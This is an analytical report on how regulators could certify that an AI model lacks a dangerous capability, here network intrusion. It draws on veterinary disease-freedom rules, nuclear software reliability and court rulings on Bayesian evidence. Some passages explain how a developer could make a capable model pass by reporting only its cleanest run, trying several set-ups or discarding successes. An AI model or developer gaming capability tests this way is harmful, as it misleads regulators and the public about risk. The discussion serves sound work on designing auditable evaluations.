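Many drug trials randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison group, so a change in the surroundings affects both groups. The developer's 60 attempts have no comparison group. However, drug researchers can't repeat an old trial under today's medical care, while a developer that has kept its old model can run it on the same network, with the same tools, in the same week as the new one. This would show how much of the difference between old and new results came from the test set-up.

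Data ownership may be the harder obstacle. According to an FDA device statistician's slides on UCSF's website, the agency preferred priors based on clinical studies that it and the company had agreed on in advance. This was partly because its staff found it hard to evaluate a subjective prior without using other companies' proprietary information. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty and a much shorter record of earlier cases, and the developer may be the only one with the relevant results. But if the regulator had access to the old models, it could rerun the tests itself.

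Many AI priors would fail the FDA's test of whether borrowing is necessary. A company studying a rare disease may have no more patients to recruit, but the developer in the running example can usually pay for more attempts. Under the trend prior, another 54 failures would raise the probability of absence to 95%, and the developer would not need to argue for a more favourable prior. Borrowing is easier to justify when each result is expensive, as in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which needed 153 volunteers.

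## How do other fields certify that something is absent?

Vets who declare a country free of a cattle disease have to show that something is absent, and so do engineers who claim that a reactor's safety software has almost no chance of failing. People in both fields have spent decades working out how strongly a record with no detected cases or failures supports such a claim, which an official body often has to accept or reject.

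### Free from infection

Importing countries want assurance that an exporter is free of a disease, because a few infected animals can bring it in. Proving freedom with certainty would take a perfect test on every animal. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes how vets test a sample instead. They choose a *design prevalence*, the share of animals or farms they assume would be infected if the disease were present at all. The null hypothesis is that infection exists at that level or above, so the statistical test works like the one in the running example, with the design prevalence in place of the tolerated rate.

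EU law fixes both the design prevalence and the confidence level for Aujeszky's disease, a viral infection of pigs. Under rules published in 2020 on EUR-Lex, a country that wants to stay officially free of the disease must normally run surveillance every year, with a 95% chance of detecting the disease if 0.2% of pig farms are infected. On each farm, the sample must have a 95% chance of detecting it if 20% of the pigs carry antibodies. By the usual sample-size formula, that means testing 14 pigs on each of nearly 1,600 farms.

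Pigs on the same farm tend to be infected together, so testing a few pigs on each of many farms avoids the problem the developer had when it made ten attempts on each of six networks.

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) sets the standards that international trade rules draw on. Under its *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022), finding infection at any prevalence normally voids a claim of freedom, so one infected farm in 10,000 would end the claim even though that is far below the design prevalence of 0.2%. Vets can plan around 0.2% because an infection that gets in tends to spread until it reaches a level that the survey can detect.

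AI models differ because a low success rate doesn't spread. A model that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts will keep succeeding at that rate until somebody finds a better way to elicit the capability. An AI regulator therefore has to choose a tolerated rate based on how much harm that rate would do, rather than on how common successes would become if the capability were present.

### The probability of freedom

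WOAH defines "confidence" as the probability that surveillance would detect the infection if the population were infected. As in any frequentist test, this differs from the probability that the country is free of the infection. Meletis and colleagues call the first probability the *sensitivity* of surveillance, S, and the second the *probability of freedom*.

To get from one to the other, an analyst needs π, the prior probability that the country is infected. If surveillance finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

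probability of freedom = (1 − π) / (1 − π × S).

The numerator is the prior probability that the country is free. The denominator is the probability of finding nothing, either because the country is free or because it is infected and surveillance missed it. The formula assumes that vets investigate every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out, so a free country never ends up with a positive finding.

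With a prior of 50% and a sensitivity of 90%, the probability of freedom is 0.5/0.55, or 91%.

Analysts can easily confuse the prior with the design prevalence, and Meletis and colleagues use the same symbol for both. The prior is how likely the disease is to be present, and the design prevalence is how widespread it would be if it were present. An analyst who entered a design prevalence of 0.2% as the prior would get a 99.8% probability that the disease is absent before testing any animals. In the running example, the equivalent mistake would be to treat the 5% tolerated rate as a 5% chance that the model has the capability.

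*Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* (Martin, Cameron and Greiner, 2007) introduced a method that made the formula practical for whole countries. Analysts had previously calculated confidence from representative surveys and judged other evidence, such as slaughterhouse inspections and reports from farmers, qualitatively. The new method uses a *scenario tree*, which splits the population into groups with different risks and follows an infected animal through each step that could lead to its detection. This gives a sensitivity for each source of evidence. If a blood survey would detect the disease 80% of the time and slaughterhouse inspections would detect it half the time, and the two are independent, together they miss it 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, of the time and detect it the other 90%, which is the figure in the example.

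Scenario trees also let vets concentrate on the farms most likely to be infected, as *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* describes for two cattle diseases in Switzerland. If some farms are three times as likely as the average farm to be infected, testing about 500 of them provides as much evidence as testing 1,500 farms chosen at random. If the true ratio is lower than three, the survey will be too small.

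The design prevalence can matter just as much. In *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, the European Food Safety Authority calculated that Sweden's surveillance samples from farmed red deer had a 43% chance of detecting this fatal brain disease if it affected 5% of the deer on an infected farm, but only a 13% chance if it affected 1%. Starting from a 50% prior that the disease was absent, the same negative samples would give a 64% probability of absence in the first case and 53% in the second.

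### How old evidence loses weight

A disease-free country can become infected later. If there is a 10% chance that the disease arrives during the year after the first clean result, the probability of freedom falls from 91% to 82% over that year. A second clean year with the same surveillance raises it to about 98%.

Further clean years add very little. With these figures, the probability can never exceed 98.8%, because at that level the yearly risk of a new introduction cancels out what a year of surveillance adds. If the country stops testing, the probability falls from 98% to 88% after one year and 79% after two.

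Repeated testing also removes most of the disagreement caused by different priors. An analyst who began by thinking infection was 90% likely would put the probability of freedom from infection at 53% after one clean year, 90% after two and 98% after three. By then, the analyst who began at 50% would put it at 99%.

Under the Bayesian method, the two could still disagree, but about the risk of introduction, which limits how high the probability of freedom can go. If that risk is 30% a year instead of 10%, the probability can't rise above about 95%. Meletis and colleagues write that the risk is almost impossible to estimate from data, because introductions are rare and happen in different circumstances. Analysts therefore have to rely on reasoned belief to estimate it.

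In the running example, a better scaffold or a new fine-tuning method would correspond to a new infection. As such methods appeared, the developer's 60 failures would become weaker evidence that the capability is absent, but nobody has measured how quickly.

WOAH asks countries to give older information less weight where possible, but does not set a rate at which the weight should fall. A country can also claim *historical freedom*, without a surveillance programme for the particular disease, if the disease has not occurred there for at least 25 years. For at least the past ten years, the country must also have controlled imports, required cases to be reported by law, run an early warning system and not vaccinated against the disease. The infection must also produce recognisable signs. Under these conditions, somebody would probably have noticed an outbreak. METR needed to make the same kind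 of assumption when it treated the lack of reports about Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence.

EU law requires a much shorter record. A country that has no outbreaks of Aujeszky's disease for two years after gaining free status can replace the fixed 95% and 0.2% figures with surveillance based on its own farming systems and risk factors. For bovine viral diarrhoea, a cattle disease, the wait is five years.

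### Which form authorities accept, and how others contest it

WOAH and the EU both write their main standards in frequentist form, as the chance of detecting infection if it is present at a stated prevalence. These rules don't require a particular probability that infection is absent. But WOAH accepts that no single method suits every case, and allows countries to combine several sources of evidence and support their methods with expert opinion. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, for example, used this flexibility to estimate the probability that Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a dangerous fox tapeworm.

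The EU has outside scientists check claims about the same tapeworm every year. *Annual assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2026* (Rusinà and Zancanaro, 2026) is the sixteenth such assessment for EFSA and covers Finland, Ireland, Northern Ireland and Norway. Among other things, the assessors examine how sensitive the detection method is and how each country chose the animals to test.

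WOAH itself grants official status for six diseases, including foot-and-mouth disease. A February 2026 draft of its *Procedures for Official Recognition of an Animal Health Status* sets out the steps. The country submits a dossier, experts assess it, and the assembly of national delegates votes. The country must then confirm every year that it still meets the conditions. WOAH suspends the status after an outbreak or a lapse in surveillance, and a country that doesn't recover it within the time limit, normally 24 months, must reapply from the beginning.

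For other diseases, a country can declare itself free. WOAH may publish the declaration after screening the paperwork, but it doesn't endorse the claim, and the country's delegate is responsible for its accuracy. Most AI developers' claims of absence are closer to these self-declarations than to official recognition, but WOAH's readers can tell which of the two they are reading.

Trading partners are more likely to challenge a country's claim to be free of a pest when they can't see how the country reached it. *Demonstrating Pest Freedom*, an Australian project on plant pests, reports that such claims are generally not transparent and are becoming less acceptable to trading partners. It proposes a Bayesian analysis built on scenario trees. A partner that receives the prior, the sensitivity and the risk of introduction as separate numbers can replace any of them and recalculate, which it can't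 do with a bare statement that the country is free of the pest. This helps to answer the usual complaint about Bayesian methods, that the prior is subjective, because a sceptical partner can substitute its own.

Sometimes the evidence can't support calling animals "free" of a disease. Classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, has a long incubation period, and vets had no way to diagnose it in a live animal. So in 2013 the EU replaced the status "free" with "negligible risk", as EFSA recounts in its *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia*. An AI regulator could similarly refuse to accept a developer's claim that a model "cannot" do a task if the evidence supports only "succeeds less than 5% of the time".

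### Software that must almost never fail

Some software acts only in an emergency, such as a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Engineers describe its reliability by the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on one occasion when the plant needs it. They want to show that failure is absent, so their evidence is a series of successes, but the arithmetic is the same as for 60 failed intrusions.

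According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), 4,602 demands without a failure support 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, assuming a uniform prior. The frequentist formula gives 4,603, so the two methods differ by one test.

Both numbers depend on the assumptions that the checker catches every failure and that test demands occur with the same frequencies as demands in real operation. Engineers call those frequencies the *operational profile*.

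Engineers can try to reproduce the conditions that reactor software is likely to meet, because a reactor doesn't search for inputs that make its protection system fail. People who want to misuse an AI model do search for prompts and tools that work, and they concentrate on the ones they find, so a test that perfectly reproduced ordinary use would still not reproduce misuse.

### Where testing runs out

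Some industries need failure rates far below 1 in 1,000. Civil aviation usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

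They argue that nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing. If an observer starts with almost no knowledge about the software and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. An observer would therefore need to see a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without failure to have an even chance of another billion. The same rule applies to the running example, where a uniform prior and 60 failed attempts left a 50% chance of a success in the next 60. Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian methods, but they note that a frequentist calculation would usually agree with a Bayesian one to within a factor of ten unless the prior was extremely strong.

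They then look for other evidence that could justify a strong prior. Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software, which may not match the product or the world it runs in.

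A developer's track record is the closest equivalent to a trend prior. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and the analyst has no other information, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects therefore leave an 8% chance of failure in the next. This calculation holds only if the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

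Combining all this evidence raises confidence, but not nearly enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini describe two alternatives. Certifiers can judge the software on other grounds, as aviation authorities did by relying on guidelines for good development practice that set no numerical failure rate. Or engineers can design the whole plant or aircraft so that it doesn't depend on nearly perfect software.

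Kaur found a similar limit for rare harmful outputs from AI models, but a tolerated rate of 5% is easily high enough to test.

### Assuming only what can be defended

An assessor may be able to defend one statement about a piece of software, such as "I am 99% sure that it fails less than once in 2,000 demands", but not a whole prior distribution. Bishop and colleagues introduced *conservative Bayesian inference*, which searches the priors that fit that statement for the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

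Before any testing, the worst prior consistent with the assessor's belief puts 99% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and the other 1% on software that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1.05%, roughly 20 times the rate the assessor was 99% sure of. One demand handled without failure rules out software that always fails. The worst prior then puts the last 1% on whichever failure rate compatible with the failure-free record would most weaken the conclusion.

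The table shows the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand for assessors with different levels of confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 (0.05%).

| Clean demands | Assessor 90% sure | 95% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.23% | 0.085% |
| 50 | 0.13% | 0.088% | 0.057% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.052% | 0.050% |

After 1,000 demands without a failure, it hardly matters which assessor was right. But none of them can ever get below 0.05%, because the worst prior assigns no probability to the software being better than that. To go lower, an assessor has to defend another claim, such as that a simple program has some chance of containing no faults at all. If the assessor who is 99% sure also gives a 50% chance that there are no faults, 1,000 demands without a failure bring the worst case down to 0.019%.

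Zhao and colleagues later applied the same idea to the probability that a claim is true. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the result. Suppose the assessor gives probability θ to a failure rate no higher than some ambitious target ε, and the claim is that the rate is below a looser limit b. The worst prior puts θ exactly at the target and everything else exactly at the limit. After n clean tests, the probability that the claim is true is at least

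θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

In one of their examples, the assessor is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and needs to claim that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the tests are independent, about 39,000 demands without a failure raise the worst-case probability that this claim is true to 99%. The analyst earlier got 92% by assuming that the AI model's success rate was either 5% or 1%, with even odds. By the same formula, 92% is the lowest possible answer for anyone who gives a 50% chance to a rate of 1% or less.

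With this method, the assessor has to defend only one or two numbers instead of a whole prior distribution, but someone still has to justify the 75%. The worst prior also depends on the question, since a prior that is cautious about the next demand may not be cautious about the next thousand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst cases for future operation without failure.

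Salako and Zhao also show that the sceptic described earlier, who suspects that the tests are correlated, can lose confidence after a very long run of tests without a failure. If the sceptic also thinks the software might be perfect, confidence levels off instead of falling. For an assessor who gives perfection a 70% chance and positive correlation a 10% chance, confidence would level off at about 87.5%, and raising it further would require some other kind of evidence.

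They don't allow for the possibility that a self-driving car's software is perfect, because it relies on machine learning and performs a complex task. A few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence in these cars than no failures would, since they are evidence that the tests aren't all repeating one another. Similarly, an occasional success in a capability test could be useful because it would show that the set-up allows the model to succeed and that the scoring detects success, which 60 failures alone can't show.

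### What nuclear regulators have accepted

The best-documented case is Sizewell B, a British reactor licensed in the early 1990s. Its main protection system ran on software and was originally required to have a failure probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues report that the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence.

The solution was to lower the reliability required of the software. Sizewell B also had a simpler hardware backup protection system, and a review found that it could support a stronger reliability claim than the software could. With that backup, the plant as a whole would be safe enough if the software failed no more than once in 1,000 demands. The regulators accepted the revised figure on qualitative evidence, including the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. The statistical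 tests came after the reactor was licensed and supported that figure with high confidence.

British guidance from the same period, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, also barred anyone from assuming in a safety case that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence.

The regulators never said how confident they needed to be in the figure of 1 in 1,000, or how confident they were. A government study group later discussed a duty to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but regulators had not adopted it when Bishop and colleagues wrote. Britain's 2006 nuclear safety principles require a check of the finished software by a team independent of the supplier, and an independent assessment of the test programme. The principles call this work "confidence-building" but give no confidence level for it.

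## Which framing can a regulator audit, contest and apply consistently?

The regulators who licensed the Sizewell B reactor never said how confident they were in its software, so outsiders had no figure to check. To do better, an AI regulator must be able to recompute a developer's claim from the records, let others challenge it, and judge other developers by the same standard.

### What an official needs to recompute the claim

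The frequentist calculation uses two numbers from the test, so anyone who knows that the model made 60 attempts and never succeeded can work out the 4.87% upper bound on a calculator. Checking that those numbers are right is harder, because they could come from a much longer record.

*Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the science manual for American federal judges, gives the example of a coin. Ten heads in the first ten tosses are strong evidence that the coin is biased, but a fair coin will probably land heads ten times in a row at some point in a few thousand tosses. Similarly, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of failing its first 60 attempts, but over 500 attempts it has about a 70% chance of failing 60 in a row at some point. A developer could report only that stretch, and its figures would still be accurate.

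Choosing among set-ups has a similar effect. Suppose the developer tries five slightly different sets of tools, makes 60 attempts with each, and reports only the run with the fewest successes. If the model's success rate is 5% with each set, there is a 21% chance that at least one run has no successes.

Excluding attempts also changes the bound. If the model succeeds three times in 63 attempts, the upper bound on its success rate is about 12%. If the developer throws out those three successes as scoring errors, 60 failures remain and the bound drops to 4.87%. Some successes really are errors, so a regulator can't just ban exclusions. An official would have to read the three transcripts to check whether the exclusions were justified.

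A Bayesian official also needs all of this except the stopping plan, which doesn't affect the posterior. Selective reporting changes the posterior, though. An analyst who started at even odds between a 5% success rate and a 1% rate put the probability that the capability was absent at 92% after 60 failures. If the analyst learns that this was the run with the fewest successes out of five, the probability falls to 82%, because a capable model had five chances to produce a run with no successes.

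The Bayesian official also needs the material behind the prior.

| What the developer chooses | Affects the frequentist claim | Affects the posterior | What an official needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which set-up to report | Yes | Yes | A list of everything the developer tried |
| Which attempts to exclude | Yes | Yes | The full log, with reasons |
| When to stop | Yes | No | A plan registered in advance |
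| Which earlier models to count | No | Yes | Results for all of them, including unreleased ones |
| How much to discount them | No | Yes | The reasons, and the accuracy of past forecasts |

Computers can log attempts automatically, but the only record of why an analyst chose a particular discount may be the analyst's own explanation. Barrett and colleagues warn that outsiders will find it hard to trust a developer's subjective probabilities if nobody else can reproduce them. They propose a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting and revising expert estimates, using language models as the experts so that other people can repeat the exercise. This would help an auditor, but a reproducible estimate can still be wrong, and a developer could try several prompts before settling on one.

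A regulator with access to the model can check the frequentist claim more directly by running the test again, whereas no single experiment can check a prior this way. The regulator should decide beforehand how to read the result, because a model with a 1% success rate is well below the threshold but would still succeed at least once in 45% of repeat tests. If the regulator and the developer had agreed to pool their attempts, one success in 120 would give an upper bound of 3.9%, which is better for the developer than the original result.

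Secrecy also affects the two claims differently. A developer that tests whether a model can help with biological weapons has good reason to hide the task, but it can publish the number of attempts and successes without helping anyone build a weapon. Outsiders can then check the arithmetic, but not whether the task was fair. The evidence for a trend prior is more likely to be a commercial secret, because it may include results for unreleased models. If the developer publishes only its posterior, outsiders can't infer the prior, since many different priors would give a 74% probability of absence after 60 failures. Redactions left readers of METR's report on Anthropic with a similar problem.

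Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, unless publication would be dangerous. Outside experts would review the justifications. For tests of an existing model, they list three main assumptions: the evaluators considered every route to harm, the proxy task was a good one, and elicitation was adequate. For forecasts about future models, they list seven, including that evaluators are tracking everything that improves capability and forecasting accurately. A developer that forecasts from a trend would therefore have more assumptions to justify than one that relies only on tests.

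This proposal would stop development of high-risk systems unless reviewers judged that the assumptions held with "very high probability". The requirement is Bayesian but sets no numerical threshold, so two reviewers could apply it quite differently.

### What a critic can attack

An outsider who doubts a frequentist claim can try to refute it by experiment. One success in 60 attempts blocks the developer's claim that the success rate is below 5%, but a critic needs seven to show that the rate is above 5%. With one to six successes, neither side can prove its case, so the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Critics may also have to test through a public interface whose safeguards hide what the model can do.

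If the developer has published its prior, anyone with a calculator can challenge a Bayesian claim. A critic can substitute a different discount or a different set of earlier models and show how much the answer changes. The developer can reply that its choice was reasonable, and often no experiment could settle the disagreement before release. Judges have dealt with similar arguments for decades, mostly in criminal trials and in lawsuits over drugs and chemicals.

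### Priors and significance in court

The best-known ruling against priors came from England. A jury convicted Denis Adams of rape after a DNA match, and the prosecution's expert put the chance of a random match at 1 in 200 million. According to the Open University, Adams was 37 and had an alibi, while the victim had described a man aged 20 to 25 and did not pick Adams out of a line-up. A defence expert suggested that the jurors assign numbers to all the evidence and combine them mathematically.

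In *Regina v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal overturned the conviction and condemned the use of Bayes' theorem, saying it "plunges the Jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". The judges pointed out that jurors who broadly agreed about a piece of evidence might still choose different percentages for it, and could settle the difference only by averaging, which would reflect nobody's view. These remarks did not bind later courts, because the method was not an issue in the appeal.

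The objection is much weaker for a regulator. Its staff can have statistical training and take weeks over a decision, and the regulator can adopt and publish one method for setting priors.

The Court of Appeal went further in 2010 in *R v T*, a murder case that *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) describes. An expert had compared the defendant's Nike trainers with shoe marks at the scene. In the forensic laboratory's database, 20% of shoes had the same sole pattern, which gave a likelihood ratio of 5. After allowing for size, wear and damage, the expert reached a ratio of about 100. The jury heard only that there was "moderate" scientific support for the view that the defendant's shoes had made the marks.

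The result depended heavily on the reference class. Under cross-examination, the expert said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole pattern over roughly ten years, and that people in Britain had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven. The periods don't match, but on those figures about one pair in 380 had the pattern. The likelihood ratio for the pattern alone would then be about 380 instead of 5.

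The court objected that the expert had not disclosed the calculation and that the data were too poor to support one. It ruled out Bayes' theorem and likelihood ratios except for DNA and possibly other fields with "a firm statistical base", in a passage quoted in Slaw's *Probability, Nike Trainers, and Murder*. A calculation based on 60 logged attempts would probably meet that standard, unlike one based on a trend across four earlier models.

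Redmayne and colleagues welcomed the demand for disclosure but thought it unwise to stop experts using likelihood ratios. If an expert writes down the numbers, another can check them, as happened in this case. Without numbers, one expert's "moderate support" may be another's "very strong support". English courts have since accepted that an expert can give an opinion on DNA evidence without reliable statistics, so an expert with little data may be safer offering a judgement than a calculation. An AI regulator that followed the courts would encourage developers to write "our model lacks the capability" without reporting their priors.

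American courts have been more willing to hear Bayesian evidence, though Kaye and Stern write that it is still rare outside parentage testing and software for complex DNA mixtures. Kaye and Stern call posterior probabilities "necessarily subjective" but accept that they relate directly to the questions a court has to decide.

Judges also misread frequentist evidence. A *p-value* is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Kaye and Stern list rulings, two of them by the Supreme Court, that treat the p-value as the probability that chance explains the results. In one Illinois drug case, the plaintiff argued that a p-value of 0.15 meant "85% certainty".

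*A Bayesian Toehold in the New Reference Guide to Epidemiology*, a post on a law blog sympathetic to defendants, recounts litigation over testosterone treatments in which AbbVie, a manufacturer, made the opposite mistake. Two experts for the plaintiffs, Gerstman and Wells, calculated an 85% posterior probability that the treatments raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. AbbVie objected that this fell short of the 95% level, although a confidence level and a posterior probability measure different things. AbbVie also called the analysis subjective, but the court admitted it. AbbVie had not explained why the analysis was less reliable than frequentist methods, which also involve subjective judgements.

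AbbVie could have made the better objection that the experts' prior was too flat. It treated as roughly equally likely that testosterone caused all heart attacks and strokes, that it prevented them all, and that it had no effect. Another company raised this problem in 2019, and the court rejected the challenge, without meaningful analysis according to the post. Publishing a prior doesn't protect anyone if the person ruling on it doesn't examine it. The plaintiffs never put the calculation before a jury. In 2023, a trial with more than 5,000 men found cardiovascular events in 7.0% of those on testosterone and 7.3% of those on a placebo, though that doesn't prove the 85% was unreasonable when the experts calculated it.

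Another court was stricter about how an expert selected evidence. In 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois excluded Wells's testimony. He had presented a different analysis, which pooled existing studies and found a "near tripling" of Parkinson's disease among people exposed to the weedkiller paraquat at work. JD Supra reports that Wells narrowed the field to eight studies and then dropped one that had found no evidence of a link, using quality criteria he chose after reading all eight. The Washington Legal Foundation (2024), an advocacy group, quotes the judge's complaint that Wells had not written down how he selected studies or given criteria that others could use to replicate his choices. A developer that picked its 60 attempts from a longer record could face the same objection, whether it used Bayesian or frequentist statistics.

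Recent amendments to the US rule on expert evidence require an expert's opinion to stay within what their method can reliably support, according to Atlantic Legal Foundation's *ALF Urges 7th Circuit To Affirm District Court’s Rule 702 “Daubert” Order*. An expert could not testify that a model "cannot" take over the network based on 60 failures alone.

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the US Supreme Court refused to rule that reports of a drug's side effects matter to investors only if they are statistically significant. If an AI company didn't disclose its model's few successes at a dangerous task because they weren't statistically significant, shareholders could similarly argue that it should have disclosed them.

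### How courts review a regulator's judgement

If a developer challenges a regulator's decision in an American court, the judge usually asks whether the agency acted arbitrarily, rather than deciding afresh whether the model has the capability. In *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety, the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to their choice. In a nuclear waste case the same year, it told judges to defer most when an agency makes scientific predictions within its own field. Since *Loper Bright* in 2024, judges have decided for themselves what a statute means. A judge might therefore rule independently on what "capability" means in a law, but would probably accept either a 95% upper bound or a 95% posterior if the agency had explained its choice.

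EU courts look for manifest errors when they review the Commission's complex technical assessments. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete enough, and whether it can support the conclusion. Judges could apply that standard fairly easily to a log of 60 attempts, but they would find it harder to decide whether one tenth was a reliable discount for an earlier model.

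US and EU courts sometimes use language that sounds Bayesian. The leading opinion in a 1980 US Supreme Court case about benzene required the workplace safety agency to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but let it err on the side of caution. The Court of Justice used "more likely than not" for EU merger decisions in 2023, but neither court asked for a calculated posterior probability.

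European procedure creates a difficulty for trend priors. The best evidence about a new model may be the results of competitors' unreleased models, which the Commission would have to keep confidential. In *Hoffmann-La Roche*, a 1979 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't use documents against a company if keeping them secret prevents the company from responding effectively. A developer could make the same argument about a prior built on its competitors' confidential results.

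A developer can go to court if the regulator rejects its claim, but a member of the public who thinks the regulator accepted a weak claim usually can't. US courts require a concrete injury, and EU courts generally require that a decision affect the person directly and individually. Regulators would therefore be sued much more often for finding a capability that was absent than for missing one that was present. If priors were chosen separately for each model, developers could litigate each one. With a fixed number of attempts and a fixed tolerated rate, most of that argument would take place once, when the regulator adopted the rule.

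### Severity, likelihood and belief

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends frequentist testing in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). In her account, a claim has passed a *severe* test if the test would very probably have exposed any flaw in the claim. If a model fails 60 out of 60 attempts, the severity of that test for the claim "the success rate is below 5%" is the chance that a model with a 5% rate would have succeeded at least once, which is 95.4%. For "below 3%" it is 84%, and for "below 1%" only 45%. The 60 failures are therefore good grounds for claiming a rate below 5%, but not for claiming one below 1%.

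Severity also explains why hidden choices matter. If the developer would have kept trying set-ups until one gave a clean run, the procedure had little chance of exposing a capable model, even though all 60 failures are real. A set-up that made success impossible would have a severity of zero. Severity is useful to a regulator because it raises the question of how a capable model could have produced this record, but it doesn't reflect how common capable models are.

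Richard Royall, a biostatistician, argued in *Statistical Evidence* (1997) that three questions need separate answers: what the data show, what to believe, and what to do. He answered the first with the likelihood ratio alone, and suggested calling a ratio of 8 fairly strong evidence and 32 strong. Sixty failures in a row favour a 1% success rate over a 5% one by a factor of 12, and reaching 32 would take 85.

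Royall's separation is attractive to a regulator that doesn't trust developers to choose their own priors, because a developer can report a likelihood ratio without a prior. But the ratio compares two exact success rates, while the legal question is whether the rate is above or below 5%. To get a single ratio for that question, somebody has to weight all the rates on each side of 5%, and those weights are a kind of prior.

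Bayesians reply that an analysis relies on a prior whether or not anyone writes it down. I. J. Good, a British statistician, complained that his opponents hid their judgements while Bayesians stated theirs. Defenders of probability in legal reasoning also deny that stated beliefs have to be arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), they think degrees of belief should reflect the available evidence, including observed frequencies, and that a range is acceptable when nobody can justify an exact number.

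Good's complaint is fair if a regulator takes a frequentist certificate to mean that the model is 95% likely to be safe. It is less fair if the regulator claims only to limit the share of capable models that pass, because that limit holds whatever mix of models developers submit.

### The same test as models improve

Suppose developers submit 100 models for the 60-attempt test. The capable ones succeed on 5% of attempts and the rest on 0.5%. A capable model then has a 4.6% chance of passing, and each of the others has a 74% chance. The table shows the average results for different mixes of the two kinds of model.

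| Capable models out of 100 | Certificates issued | Wrong certificates | Share wrong | Failures needed to keep the share below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 52 |
| 30 | 53 | 1.4 | 2.6% | 81 |
| 60 | 32 | 2.8 | 8.5% | 109 |
| 90 | 12 | 4.1 | 36% | 147 |

The test and its confidence level are the same throughout, but a certificate provides less assurance as capable models become more common.

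How much this matters depends on what the certificate is for. Someone who relies on a single certificate will care about the share of certificates that are wrong. The danger to the public depends more on the number of capable models that pass, which the frequentist test limits as intended. That number rises from about half a model to about four in the table, and it would stay below five even if all 100 models were capable.

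The example also assumes the worst case, in which every capable model is exactly at the 5% threshold. If progress raised the success rate of 60 capable models to 10%, only 0.4% of certificates would be wrong, a smaller share than with ten capable models at 5%. The certificates are least reliable when many models have just reached the threshold.

A Bayesian regulator could ask for more failures as capable models became more common. If it wanted at least 95% of certificates to be right, 60 failures would be enough only while fewer than about 46 of the 100 models were capable. A frequentist regulator with the same goal would rely on that condition without stating it.

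To adjust the test, though, the regulator has to know how many models are capable, which is what it is trying to find out. The pass rate is a clue, since about 67 models pass if ten are capable and about 32 if 60 are. A falling pass rate would therefore be a sign that the certificates the regulator still issues have become less reliable, although the calculation assumes success rates of 5% and 0.5%.

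### Newcomers and established developers

Developers that use different priors can get different verdicts from identical test results. In the table below, three developers have each recorded 60 failures, and the regulator requires a 95% probability that the capability is absent.

| Developer's record | Prior | Probability of absence after 60 failures | Failures needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A series of weak models | Beta(1, 39) | 99.4% | 20 |
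| No earlier models | Beta(1, 1) | 95.6% | 58 |
| Last model succeeded about 10% of the time | Beta(4, 36) | 74% | 114 |

The newcomer needs almost three times as many failed attempts as the firm with a series of weak models, even if their new models are equally weak. On a simulated network, 38 extra attempts may be easy to run. In a laboratory trial with human volunteers, a similar difference could delay a small company for months. The established firm also has logs and past forecasts to support its prior, and a newcomer can't produce these until it has built several models.

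But a record can also count against a developer. The firm whose last model succeeded 10% of the time would not meet the requirement with the same 60 failed attempts that let the newcomer pass. The leading AI companies would often be in that position, so a trend prior might favour newcomers over them. A company could also evade the prior by fine-tuning somebody else's published model and claiming to have no record, so the regulator would have to trace where the model came from as well as who submitted it.

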